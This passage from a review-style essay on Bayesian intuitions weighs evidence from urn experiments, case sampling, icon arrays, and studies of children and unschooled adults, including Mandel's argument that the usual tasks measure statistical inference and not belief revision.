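The urn experiments do not fit this explanation well. Participants saw the balls one by one, but they knew from the start what each urn contained. To learn this by natural sampling, they would have had to see many balls from each urn and count how often a red one came from the mostly red urn. Earlier in the same article, Gigerenzer and colleagues treat such tasks as a different kind of judgement.

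The urn participants' typical answers were also far enough from the Bayesian ones to count as wrong under any of the later scoring rules. Researchers in the 1960s gave people credit for changing their minds in the right direction, so the reversal probably came partly from a change in what counted as success.

Experiments that give people the same problem in both forms are better evidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Armstrong, Spaniol and Persaud of 50 physicians at a Toronto hospital. The physicians estimated the probability of a disease given a positive test, once after going through 100 patient cases and once after reading relative frequencies. Their estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points after the cases and 33 after the text. Schulze and Hertwig report that a 2017 study by Armstrong and Spaniol also found more accurate answers with cases than with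 written probabilities.

These are large improvements over relative frequencies and probabilities, but those are the formats people find hardest. The comparison does not show that seeing cases works better than reading natural frequencies or looking at an icon array. An average error of 16 points is also far from the exact answers required in the studies of children.

Schulze and Hertwig describe their own experiment, in which children who saw the cases one after another did better than adults who read a description. The experimenter dealt the cases as cards and left them on the table in groups. By the end, each child could count something very like an icon array, so the final layout may have helped as much as the sequence did.

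People do less well when they have to rely on memory. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* cites a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower in which adults saw a series of medical records, each showing a patient's symptoms and illness, and still misjudged the probabilities. The review treats such errors as a problem for the view that the mind evolved to handle frequencies, since people are supposed to have encountered frequencies in this way, one case at a time.

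Experience also depends on which cases a person happens to see, and Schulze and Hertwig warn that statistical intuitions can go wrong when the sample is unrepresentative. A hospital physician who mostly sees people with symptoms will learn a base rate that is much too high for a screening programme. Experience can also miss rare conditions entirely. In the bowel-cancer problem, where 0.3% of people are ill, someone who meets 100 randomly chosen people has a 74% chance of meeting nobody with the disease. A written count can draw on a much larger sample, such as 10,000 people.

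### An answer without numerals

Gigerenzer and colleagues write that Bayesian intuitions require only the ability to count and to know what to count. This statement claims both that people can reach the answer without numerals and that they can tell which groups matter. Many readers will also take "Bayesian" to mean that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

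The claim about numerals has the best support. Besides the children with dyscalculia, the most striking evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Fontanari and three colleagues tested adults from two indigenous Maya groups who had never been to school or learned to read. The adults did the same task as the 5-year-olds, guessing the colour of a chip before and after hearing its shape. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* reports that they chose the likelier colour even when the box held many chips, changed their guesses appropriately after hearing the shape, and did about as well as Western adults.

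This task has no written numbers in the question or the answer, whereas the children in Study 3 had been to school and had to report two numbers. It is also much less demanding, because a guess between two colours is right half the time, and someone can see that there are more green squares than red ones without knowing how many there are of either.

Experiments with babies require even less. In one that Schulze and Hertwig describe, an experimenter draws several balls, most of them red, from a closed box and then opens the box. Eight-month-olds look longer if it contains mostly white balls, which suggests that they expected something else. The link between this surprise and later reasoning is unclear, because 3- and 4-year-olds have failed tasks that require similar judgements.

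People can therefore make rough judgements of chance without written numbers, and some can give exact answers by counting. But the children's exact answers come from samples of no more than 30 figures, and a picture of a rare disease needs too many figures for people to count in practice.

### Finding the right groups unaided

The claim that people can see for themselves which groups matter has weaker support. Study 3 cannot test it, because the children were told which figures to mark. The earlier studies in Berlin are a better guide, since those children had only the example to follow. Some found the right groups in the arrays, but many did not.

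Adults who learn from cases have the same difficulty. In *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, Mandel (2014) describes an experiment that he and Williams published in 2007. In each of 28 problems, participants saw 20 patients one after another and learned whether each carried a virus and whether each had an illness. They then judged the probability of one given the other.

A person judging how likely the illness is in someone with the virus needs to consider only the patients who have the virus. When Williams and Mandel asked how important each kind of patient was, participants also gave weight to patients who could not affect the answer, and so gave too little to those who could.

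This is close to the natural sampling that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagined for a physician working without writing, and it involved no numerals. The participants had all the information they needed but still used some of the wrong cases. Removing the notation eliminates one source of error, but people still have to work out what the question is about.

People can choose correctly in the chip task without considering how many chips there are of each colour, so it is not a clear counterexample. A stricter test would use a box with ten red chips, four of them square, and three green chips, all square. A square chip drawn from this box is more likely to be red, by 4 to 3, but someone who ignores how common the colours are will guess green.

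### Counting and changing one's mind

Mandel mainly objects that the usual problems do not measure belief revision. A person who revises a belief has one opinion before seeing the evidence and another afterwards. In the mammography problem, the reader receives the base rate and the test result together and gives a single answer. Researchers assume, without asking, that the base rate was the reader's earlier belief. Mandel finds it odd that researchers who believed people ignore base rates kept making this assumption.

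The assumption matters because a person's prior belief can reasonably differ from the base rate. The mammography problem gives a base rate of 1%, and the answer is 7.8%. Suppose a particular woman has other characteristics that raise her risk to 5% before the test. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, her probability of cancer after a positive result is

(.05 × .80) / (.05 × .80 + .95 × .096) = .30

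or 30%. Someone who counts the women in the problem and answers 7.8% has read the table correctly but would mislead this patient. Two people can also start from different beliefs, reach different answers, and both follow Bayes' rule. Mandel therefore suggests calling the usual task "statistical inference" instead of Bayesian reasoning. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* makes the same complaint, and Fenwick and colleagues repeated his call for a richer idea of "what it is to 'be Bayesian'" in 2026.

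Gigerenzer and colleagues can reply that the count equals the posterior probability when the sample supplies the base rate. Mandel gives the same short formula, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic. Gigerenzer and colleagues' definition of a Bayesian intuition also requires only an exact answer from someone without training, not a change of belief, so the children who answered "4 out of 16" meet it.

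The reply supports using the word but doesn't answer the objection. Two different procedures can give the same number, and a child can count 4 out of 16 without any prior belief about wands. The wand problem also could not show a change of belief, because the hat provides no evidence about the wand.

Tasks that present evidence in stages, such as the urn experiments, come closer to testing belief revision. Williams and Mandel asked participants for only one judgement, after the cases, and did not ask what they believed beforehand, but found something like the caution of the urn participants. People overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. Williams and Mandel could detect this pattern only because the correct answers ranged from 0 to 100%, since a single problem would have shown an error in only one direction.

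Even this does not prove that people use some other rule. Anyone who remembers the cases imperfectly will tend to give answers closer to the middle, since an estimate of a probability near zero has more room to be too high than too low. In Renkert and colleagues' model of the coin task, estimates also move towards the middle because people combine an uncertain memory with their knowledge of which quantities are usual, as Bayes' rule requires. An experiment would have to measure both memory and earlier beliefs to tell these possibilities apart, and the studies of children with icon arrays measured neither.
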